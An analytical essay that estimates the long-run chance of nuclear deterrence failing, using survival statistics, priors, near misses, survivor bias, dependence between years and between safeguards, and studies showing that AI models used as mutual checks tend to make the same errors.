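In October 2022, after an attack on the Kerch Bridge between Russia and Crimea, commentators gave probabilities of nuclear use ranging from 10 to 25 per cent. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* objects to assigning such probabilities at all. It reports an exchange in which Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argued to Seth Baum that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, and that turning such a frequency into a probability is meaningless. Baum replied that this counts only against frequentists, who infer a probability from how often similar events have happened. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which they can hold even about a rare event and revise as evidence comes in.

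Brookings accepts that Bayesian reasoning can help people keep their own beliefs consistent, but sees no way to decide between different people's estimates. Kennedy's and Bundy's differed by a factor of at least thirty, though they had much the same information. It adds that outside observers will tend to guess too high because they hear every public threat but not the private messages that calm things down, so their estimates rise with each threat and seldom fall. It recommends saying that something is "very" likely or more likely than yesterday, and working to close off the paths that lead to nuclear use.

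Describing probabilities in words also causes problems, as Williams and colleagues point out. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 per cent chance of success and told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

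Officials also act on probabilities. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report that American intelligence saw a 50 per cent chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. Fear of nuclear use was also one reason the United States hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Since such estimates influence policy anyway, it seems better to make them public so that others can question how they were reached.

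Another defence is that people who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about what would reduce it. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed the other had done so. Someone who thinks both figures are ten times too high can still take the estimated two-thirds reduction seriously.

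The Carnegie workshops only partly support this defence. In their estimates, participants rated similar steps as the most valuable to block, mainly those high on the escalation ladder. But when the organisers asked each participant for a practical way to block the most valuable step, many struggled, and most participants probably suggested what they would have suggested before the exercise.

A long peace is much less likely under some subjective estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war than under others, so there is some basis for judging between them, contrary to what Brookings says. But Brookings is right that no available evidence can decide between a yearly chance of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent.

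### What follows from survival alone

No nuclear war occurred in the 77 years from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, to 2026. If the chance of war was p in each year and the years were independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)⁷⁷. This is 5 per cent when p is about 3.8 per cent and lower when p is higher, so statisticians would call 3.8 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on p. Barrett and colleagues applied the same test to 37 years and got a bound of 8 per cent.

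The record gives no lower bound. A hazard of zero fits 77 peaceful years perfectly, and so does one in a billion.

To get further, we need a prior, which states how credible each possible hazard was before the record began. The simplest is the uniform prior, which Barrett and colleagues used for decisions to launch. It treats every value of p from zero to one as equally credible. After 77 peaceful years, the credibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)⁷⁷, so high hazards have very little credibility. The average of p is then 1/79, or about 1.27 per cent.

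It is tempting to put this average into the formula for compounding. At a fixed hazard of 1/79 a year, the chance of lasting another century is 28 per cent, and the chance of lasting another millennium is 0.0003 per cent. But this treats p as known when it is only a best guess. The right procedure is to work out the chance of survival for every possible p and then average the results, giving each the weight that the record has left it:

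∫₀¹ 78(1 − p)⁷⁷ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 78/(78 + n)

This gives 44 per cent for another century and 7 per cent for another millennium.

A simpler case shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent a year. The average is 1 per cent, and at a fixed 1 per cent the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a thousand years is about 0.004 per cent. The true chance is 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the hazard is zero. Using the average ignores the possibility that the hazard is low, which accounts for nearly all the chance of a very long peace.

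When the hazard is unknown, the best estimate of it also falls with each peaceful year. The estimated chance of war in the coming year is 1/79 now and would be 1/179 after another hundred peaceful years. The world might have become safer by then, but the estimate would fall even if it hadn't, because people would have better evidence that the hazard had been low all along.

The conclusion that deterrence eventually fails still holds after this correction, since 78/(78 + n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it shrinks much more slowly. Failure becomes 99 per cent probable after about 7,700 years if the hazard is unknown, compared with about 360 years if it is fixed at 1/79.

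These estimates depend on the prior, and the uniform prior is hard to defend as anyone's real opinion. Someone who held it in 1949 would have given even odds that the yearly chance of nuclear war was above 50 per cent. Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near zero and near one, and Lundgren uses it when he has no other information. Another option is to treat each tenfold range as equally likely, so that a yearly chance between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent is as likely as one between 1 and 10 per cent. This prior needs a lowest value, which is one in a million in the table.

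| Assumption about the hazard | War in the next year | Peace for another century | Peace for another millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/79 | 1.27% | 28% | 0.0003% |
| Unknown, uniform prior | 1.27% | 44% | 7% |
| Unknown, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 66% | 27% |
| Unknown, equal weight to each tenfold range | 0.14% | 91% | 70% |

Every row uses the same 77-year record, but the estimates differ by a factor of nine for next year and range from almost zero to more than 50% for the next millennium.

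These priors all give no weight to a yearly hazard of exactly zero. Someone who in 1949 had given zero a 10 per cent chance and spread the rest evenly over all possible hazards would now be about 90 per cent sure that deterrence never fails. Most of that confidence would come from having put most of the other 90 per cent on very high hazards, which the record soon refuted. A long peace can therefore make Schlesinger's view look very well supported when it is compared with a bad enough alternative.

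### Near misses

Hellman hopes to learn more by looking at how close the peaceful years came to war. He compares each year to a coin toss and argues that a coin that wobbles on its edge before falling the right way should worry us more than one that falls flat at once. He gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger from these earlier failures, which followed part of the same sequence as the crash.

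The nuclear record also has plenty of near misses. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through three of the four steps needed to arm it, as Rethink Priorities recounts. During the Cuban crisis, fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort home a U-2 spy plane that had strayed over the Soviet Union. Hellman notes that each pilot's discipline was the only safeguard against the missiles' use. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade Cuba, not knowing that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

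Counting such incidents adds almost nothing to the estimate, however. Suppose there were 60 in those 77 years, the number Baum and colleagues list, and that all were alike and independent. Since none led to war, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that any one would is about 4.9 per cent. With 60 incidents in 77 years, that makes 3.8 per cent a year, the same bound as before. If there were really 600, the bound for each incident would be about a tenth as high, but there would be ten times as many incidents, so the yearly bound would barely change. Near misses change the estimate only if we know from some other source how close they came to war.

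Engineers had such a source for Concorde, because they could look at fires on other aircraft. Estimates for nuclear incidents are mostly guesswork. Hellman suggests that the chance of the Soviet submarine firing its torpedo in 1962 was around 25 per cent, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. Two men are a very small sample, and the story is disputed. Phillips guessed that each mishap on his list might have had a 1 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, or even 10 per cent. Over forty independent mishaps, the chance of escaping war would be 67 per cent at the lower guess and 1.5 per cent at the higher one. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the higher guess but very weak evidence against the lower one.

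Historians don't agree on how close past incidents came to nuclear war either. Baum and colleagues contrast two studies. A 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others holds that many incidents came quite close, while a 2017 study by Bruno Tertrais holds that none has since the Second World War. Baum and colleagues decline to give any probability themselves because it would take too much guesswork at this stage.

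Rethink Priorities notes that many of the false alarms ended when somebody looked for other signs of attack, found none and called off the alert. In 1960, an American warning system reported Soviet missiles with 99.9 per cent certainty after its radar picked up the rising moon. Officers dismissed the report when no other system confirmed it. Twenty such alarms could reflect repeated luck or a procedure that works. The procedure seems the better explanation for alarms like this one, where officers could check one sensor against another. It doesn't explain the U-2 flight well, because nothing in the system would have stopped a frightened pilot.

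### Survivor bias

One objection to treating the peaceful record as evidence of a low hazard is that people can only look back on a history they survived. If nuclear war would have killed everyone, every observer in 2026 would look back on 77 years of peace, whether the hazard had been one in a million or one in three. On this view, we cannot tell from the record which hazard was the real one, and even the upper bound of 3.8 per cent is worthless. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom have called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

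This argument has an obvious weakness when applied to nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. A single bomb dropped on a battlefield would leave nearly everyone alive. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war since 1949 had been 5 per cent a year, and that a war would have killed 80 per cent of humanity, the figure that Lundgren uses for a war followed by nuclear winter. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war would then be only about 2 per cent. If we count everyone who might be alive in 2026, weighting each possible history by its probability, about 9 per cent of them would live in a history without nuclear war. Being in that group is still good evidence against a yearly chance of 5 per cent, though weaker than the 2 per cent figure suggests. The evidence disappears only if war would have killed almost everybody.

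Some critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, think the objection fails even for a war that would kill everybody. In a well-known thought experiment, all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss the prisoner. The prisoner could never have observed the other outcome, but the survival still needs an explanation. It is much more likely if the marksmen meant to miss, so it is evidence that they did. Similarly, someone already alive in 1949 was more likely to reach 2026 if the hazard was low. The case is less clear for people born later, who might never have existed if there had been a war, and philosophers disagree about what they may infer from their own existence.

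Survivor bias has little effect on the number of near misses. If each incident has a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, the histories that people survive contain incidents at 95 per cent of the true rate. The chance that an incident ends in war is harder to estimate. Sixty incidents that all ended harmlessly look like strong evidence that each was fairly safe, but if the objection is right, survivors would always see such a record, however dangerous the incidents were. Historians can get around this by asking how near each incident came to the next step, since a dangerous incident leaves different evidence from a safe one even when both end harmlessly. This requires detailed records, and the American warning centre has not released its false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s.

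## Whether one year's risk is independent of the next

The compounding formula assumes that the years don't affect one another. Nye rejects this assumption and compares the risk of war to loaded dice. In his example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made war less likely in 1963 because it had taught or frightened the leaders who went through it.

Nye has some evidence that fear affected the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers at Harvard interviewed participants on its twenty-fifth anniversary and learned that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war had deterred Kennedy, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. He accepted a compromise that included quietly removing American missiles from Turkey. This is good evidence that leaders become careful during a crisis, but weaker evidence of how long they stay careful afterwards.

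The assumption that Nye attacks is common in formal work on war. In 1942 the political scientist Quincy Wright applied the same formula to crises instead of years, with p as the chance that a single crisis becomes a war. Cioffi-Revilla (1989), in *Mathematical Contributions to the Scientific Understanding of War*, notes that Wright's formula treats crises as independent. He applies it to crises between major powers, about 13 per cent of which had led to war over the previous century and a half. At that rate, war becomes slightly more likely than not after five crises. If leaders learn from each crisis they survive, 13 per cent may be too high for later ones.

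### Compounding without independence

The argument that deterrence eventually fails holds even if one year's risk is not independent of the next, provided that the risk each year is at least some fixed ε > 0, whatever happened in earlier years.

Let S(n) be the chance of surviving n periods. A regime that survives n periods must survive the first n − 1 and then one more, so

S(n) = S(n − 1) × (chance of surviving period n, given survival until then)

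The last factor is an average over all the histories that the regime might have had, some calm and others full of crises. In each of them the chance of surviving the next period is at most 1 − ε, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. Therefore

S(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × S(n − 1)

The same step applies to S(n − 1), S(n − 2) and so on back to S(0), which is 1. This gives

S(n) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

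and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Suppose the hazard is 2 per cent in an ordinary year but only 0.5 per cent in each of the ten years after a crisis. One year's risk then depends on what happened in earlier years, as Nye describes. But because the hazard never falls below 0.5 per cent, the chance of surviving 500 years is still at most 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent.

Nye's objection defeats the argument only if leaders can keep learning from earlier years until the annual risk is as close to zero as anyone likes. Showing that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made 1963 safer doesn't establish this. Nye does write that the right choices can, in principle, bring the probability "close to the asymptote", the level that a falling curve approaches but never reaches. He may be right if that level is zero, but if it is 0.01 per cent a year, deterrence still eventually fails.

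Nye concedes that purely accidental war might fit the model of a coin flip, which suggests that the annual hazard has a minimum. If faulty equipment has a 0.01 per cent chance of starting a war in any year, however careful leaders have become, the total hazard can't fall below 0.01 per cent. Nye answers that such wars are rare and might stay limited, and that a limited war might frighten governments into preventing a larger one. This answer works only if large wars alone count as breakdowns. Scouras counts any detonation other than a test, so by his definition the limited war would already be a failure.

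Nye could also accept that the annual risk has a floor and deny that it matters. At 0.01 per cent a year the half-life is about 6,900 years, and he remarks that in 8,000 years people may have more pressing concerns than nuclear war. This seems to be his best reply, but it concerns the time horizon rather than loaded dice.

### Learning, complacency and repeated crises

A lesson from one crisis could remove the floor only if it lasted. Some lessons last because they become part of equipment and procedure. Nye mentions Permissive Action Links, special locks that improved control over nuclear weapons. These locks keep working even after everyone has forgotten why they were fitted. But the fear caused by a crisis stays with the people who felt it, and nobody who managed the Cuban crisis is still in office.

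If calm makes leaders complacent, the caution they learn from a crisis may not last. Fear prevents crises for a time, but it fades in the quiet years until another crisis renews it. Suppose each crisis frightens governments enough to reduce the risk of war to zero for the next 25 years, after which they forget and enter another. If each crisis had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in war, which was Bundy's figure for Cuba, there would be 40 crises in a thousand years and a 33 per cent chance that at least one ended in war. The risk would be zero in most years, so there would be no yearly floor above zero, but there would be a floor of 1 per cent for every 25 years, and the proof works equally well with periods of that length.

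Crises can also make later crises more likely. A government that backs down in one may feel that it can't back down again. Many historians think Russia felt this way in the summer of 1914, after its retreat over Bosnia in 1909. Nye's example of Cuba is a single case, so it doesn't establish that frightened leaders usually become more cautious.

A long peace can be more likely when dangerous years are bunched together, provided there are no more of them overall. Suppose that one year in five is tense, with a hazard of 5 per cent, and the others are calm, with a hazard of 0.1 per cent. The average hazard is about 1.1 per cent. If tense years fall at random, the chance of getting through 50 years without war is 58 per cent. If instead each 50-year era is either tense throughout or calm throughout, with a one-in-five chance of being tense, that chance rises to 78 per cent. A tense era is very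 likely to end in war, but it can do so only once, and the other four eras in five face only the lower hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard has the same effect, as the estimates from the peaceful record showed.

### Safeguards that fail together

Dependence also occurs within a single period, between the safeguards meant to stop an error from becoming a war. It affects how large the hazard is in that period.

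Suppose three checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 false alarms. Now suppose they share a flaw, such as an error in a database they all use, that makes all three wrongly confirm 1 per cent of false alarms. Each check still fails one time in ten overall, so testing each one separately would not reveal the flaw. But because of this common-cause failure, as engineers call it, all three now fail together about once in 100 false alarms.

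The usual remedies do little about it:

| Arrangement | All checks fail, if independent | All checks fail, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks, each failing 1 time in 10 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| Four checks, each failing 1 time in 10 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Three checks, each failing 1 time in 20 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

With one such alarm a year, the shared flaw would raise the hazard from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, and cut the half-life of peace from about 693 years to less than 70. Very weak dependence would be enough to do this. The correlation between any two of these checks is only 0.09, on the usual scale where zero means that errors are unrelated and one means that they always coincide.

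Shared failures don't always make things worse. Cioffi-Revilla follows a list of requirements for a deterrent force that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published in 1959. The force must operate steadily in peacetime at an affordable cost, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. Cioffi-Revilla multiplies the reliabilities as if they were independent and concludes that the whole is always less reliable than its weakest part. By this calculation, six requirements that are each met 95 per cent of the time would all be met only 74 per cent of the time.

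That conclusion also depends on the six failing independently. If they tended to fail on the same occasions, they would also tend to succeed together, and the force could be up to 95 per cent reliable. Common-cause failure is dangerous when one working safeguard is enough to prevent disaster, because it can disable the backups too.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Armed forces that use several AI systems to check one another would rely on those systems to fail at different times. Software experiments give reason to doubt that they would. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked programmers to write separate versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment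 with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have provided much more data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a set of tests run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

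When a check has only two possible answers, such as "attack" or "no attack", two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so it matters how often they are wrong about the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

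Kohli converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes. For k models, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more similar models can't raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two votes by this measure. But they used the same collection of human-labelled sentences, so their result is only partly a separate confirmation.

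Newer and more accurate models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64 per cent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two of these models would therefore fail together in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent under independence.

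Mixing strong and weak models helped somewhat by making their votes more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a vote among the three leading models alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

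Correlations between pairs can also fail to reveal a flaw that disables everything at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times the number implied by the pairwise correlations. This excess resembles the effect of the shared flaw in the example of the three checks, although it rests on few cases and did not appear in every subject.

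Some answers counted as shared errors are not wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions on a large test, but at least some of the agreement came from flaws in the test. Kohli's sentence pairs may have the same problem, since human readers often disagreed about them. But when Kohli looked only at pairs on which at least 80 per cent of readers agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

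Another possible explanation for the correlation is that some cases are hard for every model. Hossain and colleagues found that shared difficulty accounted for part of the correlation among leading models, but not all of it. This finding matters less to someone who relies on the models as safeguards than to someone studying whether they work alike, because a false alarm that is hard for every check to recognise is itself a common cause of failure.

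### From test questions to military systems

None of these studies tested a military system, so their figures shouldn't be used directly to estimate the chance of war. Hossain and colleagues warn against applying theirs even to substantially different language-model tasks, and comparing written answers is very different from looking for missiles in radar data. The closest comparison is a medical study, *ClinEdge* (2026), in which seven AI systems assessed 32 patient cases, several of which included X-rays. All seven failed on 11 of the cases, and all missed the same fracture on one hip X-ray. But the systems' verdicts agreed 74 per cent of the time, only moderately more than the 67 per cent expected if they were independent, and 32 cases is a very small sample.

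Military checks could be more independent of one another than language models are, because they can use different physical signals. In 1960 the rising moon set off a false alarm on an American radar but not on the other warning systems. A program that reads radar data and another that reads satellite images would make the same mistake only if each went wrong for a separate reason.

The two programs could still share a weakness. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train both programs partly on simulations, and a wrong assumption in a common simulation could affect both. Judging by the results for language models, buying the programs from different companies would give little protection. An enemy might also search for a shared weakness. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes, inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure.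 Tests on ordinary questions don't include such inputs, so they may understate this danger.

An armed force could test its safeguards by running the same alarms through all of them and counting how often they fail together. To be 95 per cent confident that three safeguards fail together less than once in 1,000 alarms, it would need about 3,000 alarms with no joint failure. Serious alarms are much too rare for that. In the years for which the United States published figures, its officers held at most two Threat Assessment Conferences a year, so 3,000 would take at least 1,500 years at that rate. Nearly all the alarms would have to be simulated, and the people who design them may overlook the same things as the people who designed the safeguards.

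## Whether the risk stays constant

If the risk of breakdown in each period never drops below some fixed level above zero, a deterrence regime is certain to fail eventually. If the risk keeps falling towards zero, failure may still be certain, depending on how fast the risk falls.

### How fast the hazard must fall

Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the hazard in the second, and so on. The survival probability after n years is

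(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

As long as every hazard is below one, the regime is certain to fail eventually if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is infinite, and has some chance of lasting forever if the sum is finite.

Both halves of this rule have short proofs. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so the survival probability is at most e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards so far. If H grows without limit, the survival probability shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. A regime that reaches that year will more likely than not last for ever, because the chance of a later breakdown can't exceed the sum of the remaining hazards. As long as no earlier year brings certain failure, the regime has some chance of reaching that year, and so some chance of lasting for ever. The rule doesn't require the years to be independent,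 because each hazard is already the chance of breakdown given survival until then.

In Richard Garwin's calculation, which Nye quotes in The Strategist, the yearly chance of nuclear war starts at 1 per cent and falls each year to 80 per cent of the previous year's level. The yearly chances (1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on) have a finite sum of 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent, which is Garwin's figure for the chance of nuclear war "for all time". Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding war instead gives a 4.9 per cent chance that war ever occurs.

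Nye comments that "we can live moral lives with that probability". Perhaps we can, but governments would have to cut the risk by a fifth every year, which would be very demanding. By the fifty-first year, the annual risk would have to be about one in seven million. However, nearly nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first ten years. If the cuts stopped after twenty years, the hazard would stay at about 0.012 per cent and eventual failure would again be certain, but the half-life would be about 6,000 years.

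Now suppose the hazard is 1 per cent divided by the number of the year: 1 per cent in the first year, 0.5 per cent in the second and 0.33 per cent in the third. It falls towards zero, and for the first few years it falls faster than Garwin's. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so failure is eventually certain. The chance of failure is about 7 per cent over a thousand years and reaches one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ years, far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

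| Yearly hazard | Failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | Certain |
| 1%, falling by a fifth each year | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% divided by the year number | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | Certain |

For more than eighty years, Garwin's regime is more likely to have failed than the one in the last row, even though Garwin's will probably last forever and the other is certain to fail eventually.

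The risk estimated from 77 peaceful years and a uniform prior declines slowly, like the risk in the last row. It gives a 1/79 chance of war in the next year, 1/80 in the year after if peace holds, then 1/81, and so on. The sum of these chances is also infinite, which is why failure remained certain under that estimate even though each peaceful year lowered the annual risk.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, calculated the eventual probability of war from a starting probability and an annual reduction factor. If the risk falls by the same proportion each year, as in Garwin's case, the eventual probability stays below one, whatever the starting probability. If the risk doesn't fall, or if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability is one.

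The second kind of failure is easy to miss, because the risk falls every year. Suppose governments cut the hazard by 20 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the second, 12.8 per cent in the third and so on, as the easy safety measures run out. A hazard that starts at 1 per cent then levels off at about 0.35 per cent, which gives a half-life of about 200 years. This seems more realistic than Garwin's picture of arms control, since governments presumably make the easiest improvements first.

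Avenhaus and colleagues especially stress the reduction factor. If the hazard falls by the same proportion each year, the yearly hazards add up to the starting hazard divided by that proportion. From a starting hazard of 1 per cent, the eventual chance of war is 4.9 per cent if the hazard falls by 20 per cent a year, 18 per cent if it falls by 5 per cent, and 63 per cent if it falls by 1 per cent. A regime that starts at 10 per cent but improves by a fifth each year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting for ever, while one that stays at 0.1 per cent has none. Over the first century, though, the improving regime is much more dangerous, with about a 40 per cent chance of failure against 9.5 per cent for the other.

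### When the hazard rises

Snow and Caldicott feared that the danger was growing, and a growing hazard makes failure likely much sooner than a constant one. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year. It is still only 1.6 per cent in the fifth year, but the cumulative probability of failure is 43 per cent after nine years and 72 per cent after ten. At a constant 0.1 per cent, the cumulative probability would take 693 years to pass one half.

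No hazard can keep doubling for long, since this one would exceed 100 per cent in the eleventh year. But much slower growth also matters. If the hazard grew by 5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of failure would pass one half in the seventy-fourth year. Someone who measured the initial risk accurately but assumed it would stay constant would expect that to take about nine times as long.

### When the rivalry ends first

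Deterrence may also stop being needed. Suppose that in each year a rivalry has a 1 per cent chance of ending in breakdown and a 2 per cent chance of a peaceful exit, after which the danger is gone for good. Let B be the chance that breakdown ever comes. Either it comes this year, or with a chance of 97 per cent the rivalry carries on and faces the same odds again. So

B = 0.01 + 0.97B

which gives B = 1/3. Breakdown comes first about one time in three, although the hazard never falls while the rivalry lasts. The hazard floor disappears because some histories reach a point where there is nothing left to deter.

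Nye's remark in The Strategist that a longer period makes it more likely that "things may have changed" is best read as a point about such exits. Over 8,000 years there is plenty of time for a rivalry to end, but just as much for a new one to begin, which the calculation above assumes never happens. If a finished rivalry has a 1 per cent chance of resuming each year, breakdown is again certain eventually. Temporary exits only delay it, raising the average wait from 100 years to 300.

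The end of the Cold War looks more like a temporary exit from the risk than a permanent one. Both sides kept large arsenals. In 1999, eight years after the Soviet Union dissolved, an American general in Kosovo gave an order that his British subordinate feared would lead to combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Hellman recounts that the British general refused, saying he wasn't going to start a third world war for the American.

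A fixed end date limits the total risk more reliably, if people keep to it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If such a delay had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of it collapsing at some point in the fourteen years would be about 13 per cent.

### Hellman's defence of a constant rate

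Hellman assumes a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next major crisis will come, and he calls such a model "perhaps the only one possible". He knows that the risk has varied greatly. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10 per cent of all the risk since 1955, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. The hazard in that month would have been nearly eighty times the average.

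Some of his examples support him well. On 9 November 1979, somebody mistakenly put military exercise tapes into the American warning computers. A colleague woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. A forecaster in 1978 could have estimated how often such things happen, but could not have predicted that night.

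An average annual risk is enough for some purposes. If dangerous years occur at random, with each year equally likely to be one, the chance of breakdown in any future year is the average, and the compounding formula gives the right answer. Even when dangerous years come on a known schedule, the total risk over a fixed period depends little on how it is spread across the years. Ten years at 1 per cent each give a 9.6 per cent chance of breakdown, while nine perfectly safe years followed by one at 10 per cent give 10 per cent. Hellman mostly wants to know whether a child born today faces an unacceptable risk, and assuming a constant risk introduces little error there, provided that the average is right and there is no strong trend.

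An average is much less useful to a leader already in a crisis. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled what happens after a warning of attack. They concluded that there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless a superpower planned to launch its missiles on warning, before the incoming ones landed. They saw evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt this policy in a serious crisis. Using American data, they estimated that under such a policy a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

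Suppose they were right, and that lengthy crises begin in about 2 per cent of years, the rate Barrett and colleagues thought most likely. Averaged over all years, the chance of such an alarm during a crisis is then about 1 per cent a year. That average might help a government decide how much to spend on better sensors over the next thirty years, but it would badly mislead a president in the second week of a crisis, when the chance is closer to one in two. Barrett's group avoided the problem by modelling calm and tense periods separately.

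A trend makes the average misleading over long spans too. In Garwin's example, the hazard averages about 0.45 per cent a year over the first ten years. Extending that average over a thousand years gives a 99 per cent chance of war, when the true chance is 4.9 per cent.

Hellman gives this warning himself in a teaching note, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. The note assigns a yearly risk of one in a thousand a "time horizon" of 1,000 years, but adds that this does not mean expecting to survive that long, because the risk varies with time. The time horizon therefore describes how long people could expect to survive if the current risk stayed constant.

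### Whether experience lowers the risk

If states become safer as they get used to nuclear weapons, a constant rate would overstate the long-run danger. The best-known evidence comes from Horowitz (2009). *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* examined whether the length of time states had possessed the weapons was related to how they and their opponents behaved in militarized disputes. These are confrontations in which a state threatens, displays or uses military force, usually well short of war. States that had recently acquired nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with one of their own, and their opponents were more likely to respond to theirs. Over time this effect reversed.

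This fits the idea that governments learn caution. But only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and for the two with the largest arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union, the inexperienced years were also the early years of the Cold War. It is hard to tell whether they calmed down because they had grown used to the bomb or because they had settled their quarrel over Berlin. There are also exceptions to the pattern. According to a post on Good Authority, a political science site, both countries considered attacking China to stop Mao from getting the bomb. Yet China's foreign policy arguably became more accepting of the status quo once it had one.

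Fewer answered challenges would probably mean fewer crises and so a lower hazard, unless the remaining crises were more dangerous. But Horowitz's result does not show that the hazard keeps falling fast enough for its yearly values to have a finite sum, and a few decades of data could not show this.

Experience may also make states bolder. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which the temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides fear that a fight would turn nuclear. Once each side has a secure second-strike capability, that fear fades and smaller fights become safer to start. In Trager's data on nuclear-armed states, a move to nuclear stability is associated with a 950 per cent rise in the probability of a militarized dispute. If the number of disputes rises that much, each one must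 become less than a tenth as likely to end in nuclear war before the total risk falls. That may well happen, but given Trager's figure, it is unsafe to assume that rivals become less prone to disputes as their rivalry matures.

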